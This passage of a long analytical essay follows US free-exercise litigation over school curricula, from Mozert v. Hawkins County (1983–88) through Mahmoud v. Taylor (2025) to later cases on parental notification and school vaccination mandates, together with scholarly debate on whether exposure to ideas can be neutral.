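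On November 10, 1983, the board voted unanimously and without discussion to require teachers to use only the textbooks it had adopted. The middle school suspended pupils who still refused to read the Holt books, first for three days and then for another ten. When Frost went to take her daughter out of a reading class, police arrested her for trespassing, though the authorities later dropped the charges. Most of the families moved their children to Christian schools, taught them at home or sent them to public schools outside the county.

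A few teachers continued to make exceptions. One boy came back because his parents could not afford a private school, and his teacher wrote notes on his worksheets telling him not to believe certain stories. Another teacher let a girl use only the series' workbook and crossed out the parts about the stories.

The seven families, with 14 parents and 17 children among them, sued the board in December 1983. The case is named after Bob Mozert, a father of two. Concerned Women for America, a conservative Christian group, supported the parents, and the liberal group People for the American Way supported the board. The families no longer wanted the books removed. They asked the court to excuse their own children from using them and to make the board repay their private school costs.

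### The trial and Judge Hull's order

Judge Thomas Hull dismissed the case in 1984, reasoning that the books were neutral about religion. The appeals court sent it back to him for a trial, which took eight days in July 1986. By then the board accepted that the parents were sincere and that some passages offended their beliefs, and the parents accepted that the state had a compelling interest in educating children. They still disagreed about whether the reading requirement burdened the families' religion, and whether the state needed every child to use the same books.

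Frost testified that she had spent more than 200 hours on the series and had sorted her objections into seventeen categories, including evolution, pacifism, magic and "futuristic supernaturalism", by which she meant teaching that man is God. As examples of futuristic supernaturalism, she cited a passage saying that Leonardo da Vinci's creative mind came closest to "the divine touch", and a poem that she took to mean that a child could become part of anything by imagining it. She could have accepted an occasional reference to most of these themes, but she objected mainly to the message of the series as a whole. Other members of the families' churches, and even their pastors, disagreed with the families.

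The board argued that the Free Exercise Clause protects only beliefs that are central to a faith. Hull rejected this in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Public Schools* (October 1986) and asked only whether the belief was religious and sincere. That test was easier to meet than Chief Justice Burger's in *Yoder*. The parents believed that God forbade them to let their children use the series, and the board had made them choose between that duty and a free public education. Hull compared this with *Sherbert* and with *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), in which the state had refused unemployment benefits to a Jehovah's Witness who quit his factory job rather than help make weapons.

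Hull also found that the state did not need uniform textbooks. Tennessee had approved several reading series and let parents use private schools or teach at home, so it evidently believed that children could become literate citizens without the Holt books. The children who had used other readers that autumn had earned above-average grades. The state's lawyers predicted "widespread chaos" if every parent could choose a textbook, but school officials could not remember any earlier objection of this kind.

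However, Hull did not bring back the alternative readers. Witnesses had persuaded him that the families would not accept any approved secular series without changes. Adapting lessons to suit one faith might violate the Establishment Clause, the part of the First Amendment that bars government from establishing a religion. He therefore ordered the schools to let the children spend the reading period in a library or study hall, and their parents would teach them reading at home. The state's standardised tests would show whether this was working. The order covered only these children and only this subject. After a separate hearing he awarded the families $51,531, largely for private schooling and the costs of the lawsuit.

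Newspapers called the ruling "preposterous" and "absurd", according to Klein's *Judge Hull and "Scopes II"* (2021), a defence of the judge in a court historical society's newsletter. Lawyers were divided. William Ball, who had won *Yoder* for the Amish, defended Hull's order in *Opting Out of Reading Class in Tennessee* (1986), under the heading "The Only Possible Outcome". In a piece with the same main title, David Remes (1986) called it "wrong in every respect".

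### Chief Judge Lively: exposure is not a burden

The appeals court reversed Hull on August 24, 1987. All three judges ruled for the school board, but each wrote a separate opinion.

Chief Judge Lively (1987), writing for the court in *Mozert v. Hawkins City Board of Education*, adopted the county school superintendent's view that exposing pupils to something is different from teaching or promoting it. In *Sherbert* and *Thomas*, he reasoned, the state had pressured people to do work that their religion forbade. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), schools had forced Jehovah's Witness children to declare a belief by saluting the flag. Reading a story and discussing it in class neither pressured pupils to do something their religion forbade nor forced them to declare a belief. On this view, a school burdens a pupil's religion only if the pupil has to affirm or deny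 a belief, do something the religion forbids, or give up something the religion requires.

The trial evidence supported Lively on forced statements. The families produced no pupil or teacher who said any child had to affirm or deny a belief. Frost pointed to the teachers' manuals, which suggested acting out some of the stories, but a teacher with eleven years in the county's schools said she looked at the manual and then "does her own thing". Pupils could answer questions about a story by citing the Bible. Lively acknowledged that the result might have been different if a school had punished a child for disputing a text.

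Lively also thought that no secular reading course would satisfy the parents. Frost had said that her children could learn about other religions, but that if the school described those religions' practices in detail, it would also have to tell her children that the religions were wrong, which a public school cannot do. Lively distinguished civil tolerance from religious tolerance. A school may teach children to "live and let live" with people of other faiths, but not that all faiths are equally true. Frost believed that the Holt books taught the latter, but Lively found no evidence that the board had tried to teach it.

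Lively's opinion is weaker on what the families' religion forbade. Hull had found that their beliefs required them to keep their children away from the series. If so, reading it was a forbidden act, and requiring it was a burden by Lively's own test. Lively answered that nobody had shown that reading the books was forbidden, because the witnesses had said only that the books "could" or "might" lead children to wrong conclusions. But the parents had also said that letting their children read the books was itself wrong. As Stolzenberg observes, Lively treated reading as something that happens to a child, although he counted reading aloud among the activities that might have made a difference.

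### Why Yoder did not help the families

Lively thought *Yoder* was the only U.S. Supreme Court decision that might support the families, since Burger had counted exposure to worldly influences as part of the harm to the Amish. But he concluded that *Yoder* rested on "such a singular set of facts" that it could not establish a general rule. The Amish wanted to prepare their children for life in a separate farming community, and the attendance law had threatened that community's survival. The Hawkins County parents wanted their children to learn everything they needed for modern life, without some of the ideas that came with it, and nobody had shown that the reading series endangered their churches.

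Lively added that Tennessee gave the parents other ways to educate their children. They could choose a church school, where state law barred officials from regulating textbooks or curriculum, or teach them at home, where the law did not prescribe what to teach.

A private high school would not have satisfied the Amish, but a Christian school fully met the Tennessee parents' religious objection. The difficulty was the cost, which one family could not pay. In *Sherbert*, the Court had not let a state defend its refusal of benefits by arguing that the claimant could manage without them. Private schools therefore answer the claim only if the public schools required nothing that the families' religion forbade, which was the point in dispute.

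The distinction also has the odd result that a community that rejects nearly all of modern life can win an exemption from school, while parents who accept most of it cannot get their children excused from one subject. One defense of this result is that the Amish had more to lose, but the Tennessee parents were asking the state to give up much less, since their children would still have attended school and taken the state's tests.

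### Judge Kennedy: the state's reasons were strong enough

Judge Cornelia Kennedy agreed with Lively but said the board should win even if the textbooks burdened the families' religion. She thought the requirement to use them would survive strict scrutiny, because the state has a compelling interest in teaching children to think critically about controversial subjects and form their own judgments. Several of the board's witnesses had testified that children learn this only by reading and discussing difficult stories together. Another reading series would not have helped, because the parents objected to their children making up their own minds on any matter the Bible settles.

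Kennedy also argued that an opt-out would disrupt teaching. Teachers took up themes from the readers in other lessons, such as evolution in science, so they would have to learn what the families objected to, perhaps by studying Frost's long testimony, and then avoid those subjects or send the children out. She feared religious division if some children left a core subject every day because of their faith, and she expected families of other religions to ask for exemptions too.

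The argument about disruption is convincing for the first four grades. Hull had ordered the schools to excuse the children during "the normal reading period", but the younger children did not have one. Seven of the nine pupils who had used other readers in 1983 were at the middle school, so their good results show little about whether a first-grade teacher could have coped.

Kennedy had less evidence concerning the older children. The alternative arrangement had run for several weeks, and the board offered no evidence that it had caused any disruption. Predictions of chaos in Tennessee should not have been enough under the standard that Wisconsin had failed to meet in *Yoder*.

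The board's account of critical reading was also vague. Its reading expert, Dr. Farr, was asked whether the children's good grades meant they must be learning what the state wanted. He replied that critical reading was very difficult to measure. The skill may still be important, but that difficulty makes it hard to prove that an exemption would damage it.

### Judge Boggs: a real burden but no remedy

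Judge Danny Boggs agreed with the parents on almost everything but still ruled against them. He thought his colleagues had made them sound more extreme than they were. Parents may well want a school that teaches their own religion, but these parents knew that a public school could not, and they had only ever asked the court for an opt-out or different books. Skilful cross-examination had drawn out their most sweeping statements. Hull had listened to all eight days of testimony and concluded that the parents objected to the series as a whole.

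Boggs cited the Catholic Church's Index of prohibited books to show that reading can be a religious act. Until the 1960s, he wrote, a Catholic who read a listed book committed a mortal sin. If a school had required a Catholic pupil to read one, nobody would have called it mere exposure. The Tennessee parents had no official list, but the Constitution's protection is not limited to large churches with written rules.

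He also thought the burden was heavier than in the unemployment cases. The claimants in those cases stood to lose one or two thousand dollars at most, while these children stood to lose years of free education. Even the modest fees at the Christian schools were about equal to what the average resident already paid in state and local taxes.

Boggs nevertheless ruled for the board. The U.S. Supreme Court had almost never used the Free Exercise Clause to override a school board's choice of curriculum, and he thought only that Court should make such a large change. Until it did, the board was entitled to say "my way or the highway". He acknowledged that a school could therefore assign books that gave an overwhelmingly negative picture of Jews, and Jewish pupils would have no free exercise claim as long as the books did not teach religious doctrine or otherwise violate the Establishment Clause.

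Boggs described the families' position more accurately than Lively did. He also saw that future parents could easily get around Lively's rule by testifying that reading the book was a sin. His own solution is harder to defend from the families' point of view, because he accepted that they had suffered a serious burden and still ruled against them. But a lower court has to follow the Supreme Court, and he could fairly say that no precedent covered the case.

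In February 1988, the Supreme Court refused to hear the families' appeal. Hull later said that if he had erred, he had done so "on behalf of individual freedom". In recollections published alongside Klein's article in 2021, one of Hull's former law clerks thought his opt-out order was right, while another preferred his original decision to dismiss the suit. The Supreme Court rejected exposure as the deciding question in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025).

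### Can exposure be neutral?

Stolzenberg argues that the judges never dealt with the families' most difficult claim, that the books would change what their children believed. The parents also said that the books offended them and that their religion forbade the reading. Those two complaints assume that the children keep their faith, since a child who no longer believed would not feel offended or forced to sin.

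Stolzenberg argues that a school can change a child's faith without attacking it. A teacher who presents many religions fairly and leaves pupils to judge for themselves also teaches them that religion is a matter of personal opinion. Some children will then leave their parents' church. Others will stay, but now aware that their faith is one of many they might have held. Lively missed the parents' point when he said that pupils were free to give the biblical answer. The parents wanted children to learn it as the correct answer, not as an optional one. Stolzenberg does not conclude that the parents should have won, but she thinks the usual defences of liberal education all treat religious beliefs as subjective, and so cannot answer people who reject that view.

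There was little evidence that the readers had changed the children, and the parents' witnesses mostly described what could happen. One mother testified that the readers had made her son rebellious, and Paul Vitz, a psychology professor, warned that they might make Christian children wish to be different from what they were. Stolzenberg acknowledges that scholars dispute whether schools affect pupils' values much. She assumes for the sake of argument that schools have some influence, though not enough to overpower the family's. The assumption is reasonable, but nobody tested it at the trial.

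She has better grounds for doubting the board's claim to neutrality, which the board's own case undermined. The superintendent said in his affidavit that the schools taught reading, not values. Yet state law required schools to provide "character education", and the board defended the readers as essential for teaching children to make their own judgments. The board could not consistently deny that the books affected children's values while arguing that every child needed that effect.

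The choice of stories was not obviously neutral either. The parents counted 47 stories that dealt with religion or grew out of it, including three Christian stories but no Protestant ones. Vitz wanted more about Christianity and Judaism. Lively answered that members of smaller religions could then complain, and that balance "lies in the eye of the beholder". His answer is a good reason for judges not to rewrite textbooks. It also implies that no selection will look neutral to everyone, which supports letting a few children skip the book.

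### Civic education or diversity

The political theorist Stephen Macedo defends the school board without claiming that its programme was neutral. According to Van Norden's (1995) review, *Liberal Civic Education and Religious Fundamentalism*, Macedo accepted in a 1995 article that the readers placed "disproportionate burdens" on parents trying to pass on a fundamentalist faith. But he argued that citizens of a diverse country have to learn tolerance, and can do so only by meeting different beliefs. Parents therefore have no basic right to an exemption from an otherwise reasonable programme. Macedo does not want schools to promote a complete philosophy of life. He wants citizens to settle political questions on grounds they can share, and to leave religious truth aside.

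In a later book chapter, *Multiculturalism and the Religious Right*, Macedo asks how children of different religions can come to understand one another if schools do not expose them to religious diversity. He finds *Yoder* politically easier because the Amish are few and stay out of politics. Fundamentalist Protestants are numerous and politically active, so the public has a greater stake in how they learn to treat other people. He adds that the two cases may not be so different for the children.

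The facts in Hawkins County partly support him. An expert witness described the area as fairly uniform in religion, so the children were unlikely to learn much about other faiths from their classmates. The school readers may have been the best chance many of them had to do so.

But the board's rule sent most of these children to Christian schools or kept them at home, where the state had no say over the curriculum, so it did not bring them into contact with diversity. Under Hull's order they would have missed one subject and attended all the others. Boggs noted that the board knew it could not teach the children anything once they had left, but still preferred that to a partial exemption. Macedo could reply that a firm rule keeps other families from asking for exemptions, and that those who can't pay for a private school will stay. That may be true, but it means the rule mainly constrains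 poorer parents.

Van Norden raises a different objection, asking why religious people should set aside their most important beliefs when they think about politics. Macedo answers that doing so shows respect for other reasonable citizens. Van Norden suspects that this answer assumes a particular view of the self and of moral freedom. A believer who does not share that view has little reason to accept the argument. This does not trouble Macedo, who admits that his position is partisan and says that every substantive theory is.

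William Galston, another political theorist, gives more weight to the parents. His article "Two Concepts of Liberalism" (1995), published in the same symposium as Macedo's, distinguishes a liberalism that promotes autonomy from one that protects diversity. Under the first, people should examine their way of life and choose it for themselves. Under the second, which Galston prefers, the state should leave room for many ways of life, including those based on obedience and tradition. In a later book, he wrote that liberalism is about "the protection of legitimate diversity", a passage Leslie Green quotes in *Liberal Pluralism*. *After Autonomy*, a 2002 review of the later book, explains that Galston considers this the older liberal aim, which the protection of autonomous choice replaced only during the Enlightenment.

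The families had a good claim under Galston's principle. They did not try to control what other children read, and they agreed that their own children would take the state's reading tests. Frost did not want her children to make independent judgments where the Bible gives an answer. This would trouble someone who puts autonomy first, but for Galston it is not enough to justify state interference, because a life of faithful obedience can be a good one.

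Galston's tolerance depends, though, on people having a right to leave their group, as Rousselière (2006) points out. A child who has never encountered another way of life can hardly use that right, so his position also requires that children have some exposure to other beliefs. Hull's order would have provided some, since the children would have stayed in public school for everything except reading. It is less clear that a church school with an unregulated curriculum would have.

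Neither Hull nor the appeals judges considered whether any of the seventeen children disagreed with their parents. Fifteen years earlier, Justice Douglas had objected to the same omission in *Yoder*. Hull treated the parents and children as having a single claim, and the appeals court did the same when it rejected that claim.

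## Mahmoud v. Taylor (2025) and the cases that applied it

Thirty-eight years after the Hawkins County families lost, parents in Maryland won a similar challenge to school books in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). The U.S. Supreme Court held, 6–3, that a public school burdens parents' religion when it makes their children attend lessons that seriously threaten the faith the parents want to pass on. The Court granted only a preliminary injunction, which protects a party while the lawsuit continues. But its reasoning extended *Yoder*, which many judges had treated as a ruling about the Amish, to any religious family with a child in public school. Other courts have since had to decide how far that reasoning goes, most often in disputes over vaccination.

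### Five storybooks in Montgomery County

Montgomery County has just over a million residents, and one survey ranked it the most religiously diverse county in the country. Its school board concluded that the books in its English lessons included no lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender or queer (LGBTQ) characters, and it added several books with such characters for the 2022–23 school year. The lawsuit concerned five picture books for children in kindergarten to fifth grade, who are about five to eleven years old.

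In *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, a girl worries about losing her favourite uncle when he marries his boyfriend. *Prince & Knight* ends with a kingdom celebrating the marriage of two men, and *Love, Violet* is about a girl with a crush on a female classmate. In *Born Ready*, a child named Penelope tells a mother who thought she had a daughter, "I AM a boy." *Intersection Allies* introduces children from different backgrounds, and its discussion guide includes the question "What pronouns fit you best?"

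Teachers could leave the books on a shelf, recommend them to a pupil or read them aloud, but they had to use them in some way. At a summer workshop, the board suggested answers teachers could give to children's questions. If a child said that a character "can't be a boy if he was born a girl", the teacher might reply that the comment was hurtful.

At first, schools told parents when a teacher would use the books and let their children sit out. In March 2023 the board announced that it would stop doing both after that school year. An official said that schools could not cope with the growing number of requests, and that other pupils might feel stigmatised when classmates left the room. More than 1,000 parents signed a petition against the change. Hundreds, many of them Muslim or Ethiopian Orthodox, came to the board's meetings.

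Three couples sued, along with an association of parents and teachers. Tamer Mahmoud and Enas Barakat are Muslims, Chris and Melissa Persak are Catholics, and Jeff and Svitlana Roman are Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox. All three couples believed they had a religious duty to teach their children that God made people male and female. Two of the couples had moved their sons to private schools. Like the Tennessee families by the time they sued, the plaintiffs did not ask the schools to withdraw the books.

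A district judge refused an injunction. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, upheld that decision 2–1 in 2024. The majority had no evidence of how teachers were using the books, so it had no evidence that anyone had pressured a child to change their views.

### The test and the factors

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, based his test on two phrases in Burger's *Yoder* opinion. Under that test, a school requirement burdens the parents' religious exercise if it would substantially interfere with the child's religious development or poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs and practices the parents want to instil.

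Whether a school requirement substantially interferes with a child's religious development depends on the facts, Alito wrote. A court must consider what the family believes, what the school requires and how old the child is, since a five-year-old may simply accept a lesson that a teenager can weigh. It must also consider whether the school presents the material neutrally, or in a way that is hostile to religious views and puts pupils under "pressure to conform".

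Alito found against the storybooks on every point. He called them "unmistakably normative" because they present some values as things to celebrate and others as things to reject. He reasoned that a small child who reads about a whole kingdom cheering a wedding will conclude that the wedding is good, while a high school student might see that popularity does not settle the question. In *Born Ready*, Penelope's brother objects that you have to be born a boy, and their mother corrects him. Alito thought the answers suggested to teachers made matters worse, because young children trust their teachers.

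The board argued that it was merely exposing children to ideas. Alito replied that it had gone far beyond exposure, which was in any case "not the touchstone". The Court thus dropped the distinction on which Chief Judge Lively had decided *Mozert*, though Alito never mentioned the case. His test also directly addresses the claim that school books can change what a child believes, which Stolzenberg thought the *Mozert* judges had missed.

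It does not fully answer her, however, because she doubted that a school can teach about many beliefs neutrally, while Alito assumed that it can and counted neutrality in the school's favour. Parents like Vicki Frost could still lose under his test if the reading textbooks treated every faith alike.

### From the Amish to everyone else

Before 2025, several federal appeals courts had confined *Yoder* to its facts. The Second Circuit, in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), names two decisions from 2008 as examples, *Parker v. Hurley* and *Combs v. Homer-Center School District*. In *Parker*, Massachusetts parents objected to picture books about same-sex couples, much as the Maryland parents did. In *Combs*, homeschooling families in Pennsylvania objected to the state's reporting rules. The Maryland parents told the justices that appeals courts disagreed about whether compulsory lessons could burden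 religion, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court rules parents can opt out children from LGBTQ storybooks*. But the dissenters could point out that no appeals court had read *Yoder* as setting out Alito's test.

Alito said that the Court had never limited *Yoder* in this way. Burger had written that few other groups could match the Amish showing, but the Amish had wanted to take their children out of school altogether after the eighth grade. They therefore had to prove that further formal schooling would interfere with their children's religious development as a whole, which is more than parents must prove to have a child excused from a few stories.

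Requiring less proof for a smaller exemption makes sense, and it removes the advantage that *Mozert* gave to parents who reject school altogether. But Alito also accepted a different kind of proof. The Amish fathers had expert testimony to support them. In the Maryland case there had been no trial and no expert testimony on how such books affect children, and the six justices relied on their own reading of the books and the guidance.

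Alito defended this on practical grounds. Parents do not have to wait for an injury before suing, and these parents had little way to find out how teachers were using the books, because the board refused to tell them and the witnesses were small children. He could also rely on the board's own instructions. Justice Thomas quoted a concession from the record that the books might give children a new perspective "not easily contravened by their parents". The concession supports the parents' fear, but it is still a prediction.

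The ruling also changed who benefits from *Yoder*. The Maryland parents belonged to large religions whose survival was not in question, and they only had to show a threat to what they were teaching their own children.

### Smith, private schools and the board's defence

Under *Smith*, a neutral and generally applicable rule usually binds believers even when it burdens their religious exercise. The parents argued that the board's policy was not neutral, but Alito did not decide that question. He reasoned that *Smith* itself had treated *Yoder* as an exception, so a court applies strict scrutiny even to a neutral rule when the burden is "of the same character" as the one in *Yoder*.

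Alito called Scalia's theory of "hybrid" claims speculation and declined to say whether the Maryland case involved one. The dissenters objected that *Smith* had made the combination of two rights essential. They read Scalia's opinion correctly, but Alito avoided the problems of the hybrid theory. However, judges must now apply the phrase "of the same character", which Alito explained mostly by repeating Burger's words.

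L. Joe Dunman, a law professor at the University of Louisville, has criticised the basis of the right. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor's Unanswered Questions* (2026), he observes that the Court drew the right from a small group of its own decisions, not from the text or history of the First Amendment.

Alito rejected the argument Lively had used against the Tennessee parents, that they could choose private or home schooling instead. He wrote that the government may not offer free education on condition that parents accept a burden on their religion. He added that education is compulsory in Maryland, so parents who cannot find an adequate substitute face fines or imprisonment. Many private elementary schools in the county cost $10,000 a year or more, and a parent who teaches at home gives up paid work. One mother in the association expected to pay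 at least $25,000 a year to replace the help the public school had given her daughter, who had Down syndrome.

The board then had to justify its policy under strict scrutiny. Alito accepted that schools have a compelling interest in teaching without disruption, but he thought the board's other practices undermined its case because they showed it could also let some children miss a story. The board let parents withdraw children from classroom parties and, as state law required, from its unit on family life and human sexuality. It also ran separate lessons for many pupils who were still learning English, a group that made up about a quarter of its elementary pupils.

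The board argued that the sexuality unit was taught at a fixed time, while a teacher might use a storybook on any day. Alito replied that the board could schedule the storybooks too. He also rejected its objection about the number of opt-out requests, because the board knew how many religious families it served and had chosen these books anyway.

Alito's argument is a good answer to the claim that opt-outs were impossible. It also sets a much stricter standard than Judge Kennedy's in *Mozert*, where she accepted predictions of disruption. But it puts accommodating districts at a disadvantage, because each exception a district allows becomes evidence that it could allow another. A school board's lawyer might reasonably conclude that it is safer to allow no exceptions. Alito partly blocked that strategy by pointing to Pennsylvania, Minnesota and Arizona, which allow broad opt-outs without serious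 trouble.

### Thomas: recent lessons and old families

Justice Clarence Thomas joined Alito's opinion and added two arguments of his own. The first was historical. Burger had noted in *Yoder* that compulsory schooling past the eighth grade was fairly new, and that the Amish had managed without it for centuries. Thomas reasoned similarly that generations of Americans had become good citizens without the kind of teaching at issue here. Schools began teaching something like modern sex education in the 1970s, lessons on gender identity for young children are newer still, and all five storybooks had appeared within the previous decade.

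Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that this reasoning would also leave schools without a compelling reason to teach computing. Her objection is good because a subject's age is weak evidence of whether children need it now. Thomas also had no evidence like the Amish record to show what happens to children who miss these stories, except that earlier generations had never read them.

Thomas also compared the board with the Oregon voters whose school law the Court struck down in *Pierce*. Supporters of that law wanted to make immigrant children, many of them Catholic, into a particular kind of American. Thomas saw the same wish for conformity in the board's programme, and he quoted a member who had mentioned white supremacists and xenophobes when discussing opt-outs. Sotomayor supplied the rest of the remark, in which the member asked whether the schools would also have to send notices to such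 people so that they could avoid lessons on civil rights or immigration. The full remark was still an unflattering comparison, but it was less insulting than the shorter quotation suggests.

Finally, Thomas warned that a school board must not be able to defeat parents' right to opt out by weaving disputed material through every lesson.

### Sotomayor's dissent

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, read the word "prohibiting" in the Free Exercise Clause as forbidding the government to make people violate or give up their beliefs, directly or indirectly. She argued that hearing an unwelcome idea does not force anyone to do so. In *Barnette*, the flag-salute case, the Court saw no problem with letting children who objected watch their classmates salute. In 2022 the six justices in the *Mahmoud* majority had ruled that a school coach who prayed publicly with pupils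 did not coerce anyone. Sotomayor argued that if watching an authority figure pray is harmless, listening to a story about a wedding is too.

Alito answered that high school students are not kindergartners. That distinction is fair, but his order covered every use of the books in instruction, for eleven-year-olds as well as five-year-olds, whether or not a teacher gave any of the suggested answers.

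Sotomayor's main precedent was *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association* (1988), in which the Court let the government build a road through land that Native Americans used for their rituals. The dissenters in *Lyng* had quoted *Yoder*'s phrase about a "very real threat". The majority replied that they had misread *Yoder*, because Wisconsin had compelled the Amish to act against their religion, while the road compelled nobody. Alito set *Lyng* aside as a case about the government's internal affairs, although the road was to cross land that Native Americans held sacred.

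*Lyng* does not settle the Maryland case, because the law compelled the parents to send their children to school or find a substitute. Mahmoud and Barakat had also said that it would be "immoral" to expose their young son to this curriculum. If their religion forbade it, the board was making them violate their religion, and they had a claim even under Sotomayor's narrower reading. She did not address their statement. Lively had faced the same difficulty in *Mozert*.

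Much of Sotomayor's dissent argues that the majority's rule has no limit, because almost any children's book has a moral that some parent's religion will disagree with. She imagined a picture book about women scientists with the line "Girls can do it all!" and asked why parents who believe otherwise could not demand notice and an opt-out. She then cited *Mozert* as one of several real lawsuits over such things as evolution, wizards and women's achievements outside the home, but did not discuss Lively's reasoning. None of the other opinions cited *Mozert*.

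Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, expected schools to struggle because the country has more than 370 religious groups, and teachers would have to guess which of them might object to what material. She also expected poorer districts to drop controversial books because that would be cheaper, which would in practice let a few parents decide what everyone's children read. Justice Alito responded that an opt-out gives parents no control over the curriculum itself. That is formally true, but whether it holds in practice depends on how many schools drop books to avoid lawsuits, and neither justice had figures on this.

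Sotomayor also thought her colleagues had misread the evidence. Alito had called *Uncle Bobby's Wedding* "coy" about why the girl in it is upset. Sotomayor reprinted the book in full to show that the girl is upset about losing time with her uncle, which the book plainly says. She noted that the guidance suggested the answer "That comment is hurtful" for a child who had said "That's weird", a remark Alito left out. For a child who says that being gay is against her religion, the guidance suggested a gentler reply, "I understand that is what you believe, but not everyone believes that." Sotomayor did not address another line, which encouraged teachers to "disrupt the either/or thinking" of their pupils and is hard to read as advice about manners.

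Justice Sotomayor would have left the dispute to local politics. Voters had recently removed three of the seven elected board members, the schools had stopped using two of the books the parents first complained about, and the parents had never used the county's appeals process. Justice Alito replied that constitutional rights exist for people who lose such disputes. The parents had tried the political process, through a petition and months of public meetings.

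### The children's own views

None of the three opinions treats a child's wishes as a separate claim. Alito wrote about the child's religious development, but he measured it by what the parents wanted to instil. Thomas, quoting *Yoder*, warned against a state that tries to "save" children from their upbringing. Sotomayor said more about children than either. She feared that absences would harm their learning and that they would lose practice in living alongside different people. She also feared that LGBTQ pupils, over two-thirds of whom said in a national survey that they had felt unsafe at school, would suffer if the books disappeared. But these are the interests of pupils in general, and she did not ask what the objecting parents' children thought.

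The board's earlier guidelines had let pupils ask to miss a lesson for religious reasons. The Court's order gave that choice to the parents. At a board meeting in May 2023, one pupil asked to opt out of books "that go against my religious beliefs". A board member later wondered whether the pupil was "parroting dogma" learned at home. Nobody could tell whether the pupil was repeating the parents' views, and the same was true of Frieda Yoder.

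Five-year-olds rarely have settled views on these things, so the omission did little harm in this case. It matters more for older children, and the new rule has no upper age limit.

The dispute in Maryland ended on February 19, 2026, with a consent judgment, a final order that both sides accept. No court held a trial on how the books affected anyone's faith. The judgment requires the board to allow opt-outs, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026). The campaign group Moms for Liberty reports in *Montgomery County forced to pay religious families $1.5 million* that the board also agreed to give advance notice of lessons on family life and sexuality and to pay the families $1.5 million.

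### Mirabelli v. Bonta: beyond the curriculum

Less than two weeks later, the Court applied the new rule to a case that did not involve lessons. California's policies barred schools from telling parents that their child was living as a different gender at school unless the child agreed. Parents and teachers sued, and a federal judge barred the state from enforcing the policies. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended that order, describing *Mahmoud* as a narrow decision about compulsory lessons.

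In *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), an unsigned opinion of March 2, the U.S. Supreme Court restored the order for the parents while the appeal continued. The opinion describes a girl whose parents had religious objections to gender transition and did not learn that she was living as a boy at school until after she attempted suicide. The Court thought California had probably interfered with parents' religious guidance even more than Montgomery County had in *Mahmoud*. The state said its policies protected pupils' safety and privacy. The Court answered that the policies shut out "the primary protectors of children's best interests: their parents", and that the state could instead have withheld information only from parents who would abuse their children.

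The Court also ruled, again provisionally, for parents who had no religious objection. It relied on the older right under *Meyer* and *Pierce*, which it extended to taking part in decisions about a child's mental health. So *Mahmoud* had not replaced that right, although the connection between the two is still unclear. In a case note for the George Washington Law Review, Aidan Keaveney thinks the ruling adds to the uncertainty about both (Keaveney (2026), in *Supreme Court Holds Schools Likely Required to Inform Parents*).

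Justice Amy Coney Barrett stressed in a concurrence that this was only a forecast of who would win, but she also said the Ninth Circuit had significantly misunderstood *Mahmoud*. Kagan objected to settling such difficult questions in a few weeks, with thin written arguments and no hearing. Barrett's correction has already had an effect. In June a federal appeals court revived a New York mother's lawsuit over her daughter's transition at school, according to *Federal Appeals Court Revives Mother's Lawsuit Over School's Secret Sex Transition* (Coleman, 2026), published on a conservative legal site. The article reports that even the school district conceded that *Mirabelli* had partly undermined the earlier ruling against her.

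*Mirabelli* comes close to the situation that Burger avoided in *Yoder*, a conflict between parent and child. California's policy made a difference only when a child did not want the parents to know. The Court treated the child's refusal as part of the state's interest in privacy, not as the child's own claim. The suicide attempt gave those parents a strong, largely nonreligious reason to know, so the case is a poor guide to what the Court would do for a healthy fifteen-year-old who has quietly stopped believing.

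### Vaccination: a different kind of burden

Appeals courts have been much less willing to apply *Mahmoud* to vaccination. West Virginia requires schoolchildren to receive certain vaccines and exempts them only for medical reasons. Anthony and Krystle Perry, who are Christians, enrolled their daughter in a fully online public school. Sixteen months later, officials removed her because she was not fully vaccinated. A district judge ordered the school to take her back, but the Fourth Circuit reversed that order by two votes to one in *Perry v. Marteney* on April 8, 2026.

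Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson relied on more than a century of decisions upholding compulsory vaccination laws, including *Prince*, where the Court had said that religious liberty does not include exposing the community to disease. In *Smith*, the Court had also listed compulsory vaccination among the laws that a broad right to exemptions would endanger. Wilkinson distinguished *Mahmoud* by calling West Virginia's law, which did not require schools to praise vaccines, "a public health measure, not an instrument of ideological indoctrination".

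His argument is sound for an ordinary classroom, but this girl studied at home. In his dissent, summarised by Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026), Judge Paul Niemeyer pointed out that excusing her would hardly affect the spread of disease and would treat her like other children in the state who do not physically attend school. In September 2026 the Perrys asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. In their petition, filed with Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), a Christian legal organisation, they stress that West Virginia exempts children in homeschools and in small private "learning pods". If the justices accept that argument, they could rule for the family on the ground that the law is not generally applicable, without deciding whether *Mahmoud* covers vaccines.

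Other courts have taken Wilkinson's view. The Seventh Circuit had already refused to apply *Mahmoud* to a Chicago rule on reporting COVID-19 vaccination, and a federal judge in California had upheld a school vaccination mandate. The California Attorney General's *Citation of Supplemental Authority* (2026) shows that the state's lawyers sent *Perry* to the Ninth Circuit two days after it was decided, for use in a similar case, *Royce v. Bonta*, due for argument that month. None of these cases concerns what a school teaches, so they offer little evidence on whether Sotomayor was right to fear endless objections to books.

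One of the vaccination cases involved Amish schools in New York. The state repealed its religious exemption in June 2019, after the worst American measles outbreak in over twenty-five years. State auditors later found that three Amish schools were admitting unvaccinated children, and the health commissioner fined the schools a total of $118,000. The schools and several parents sued. They lost in the Second Circuit in March 2025, but in December the U.S. Supreme Court set that judgment aside and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud*. Such an order does not mean that the first result was wrong. On June 30, 2026, the Second Circuit reached the same result.

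The judges agreed that the burden might be serious but denied that it was "of the same character" as in *Yoder*. New York's law did not govern what children learned, make them affirm anything, or put school officials in the parents' place. The judges thought *Mirabelli* was different because California had hidden something central to a child's upbringing. The Amish replied that their burden was heavier than the one in *Mahmoud*, since parents can answer a lesson at home but cannot undo a vaccination. The court held that this argument confused the severity of a burden with its kind.

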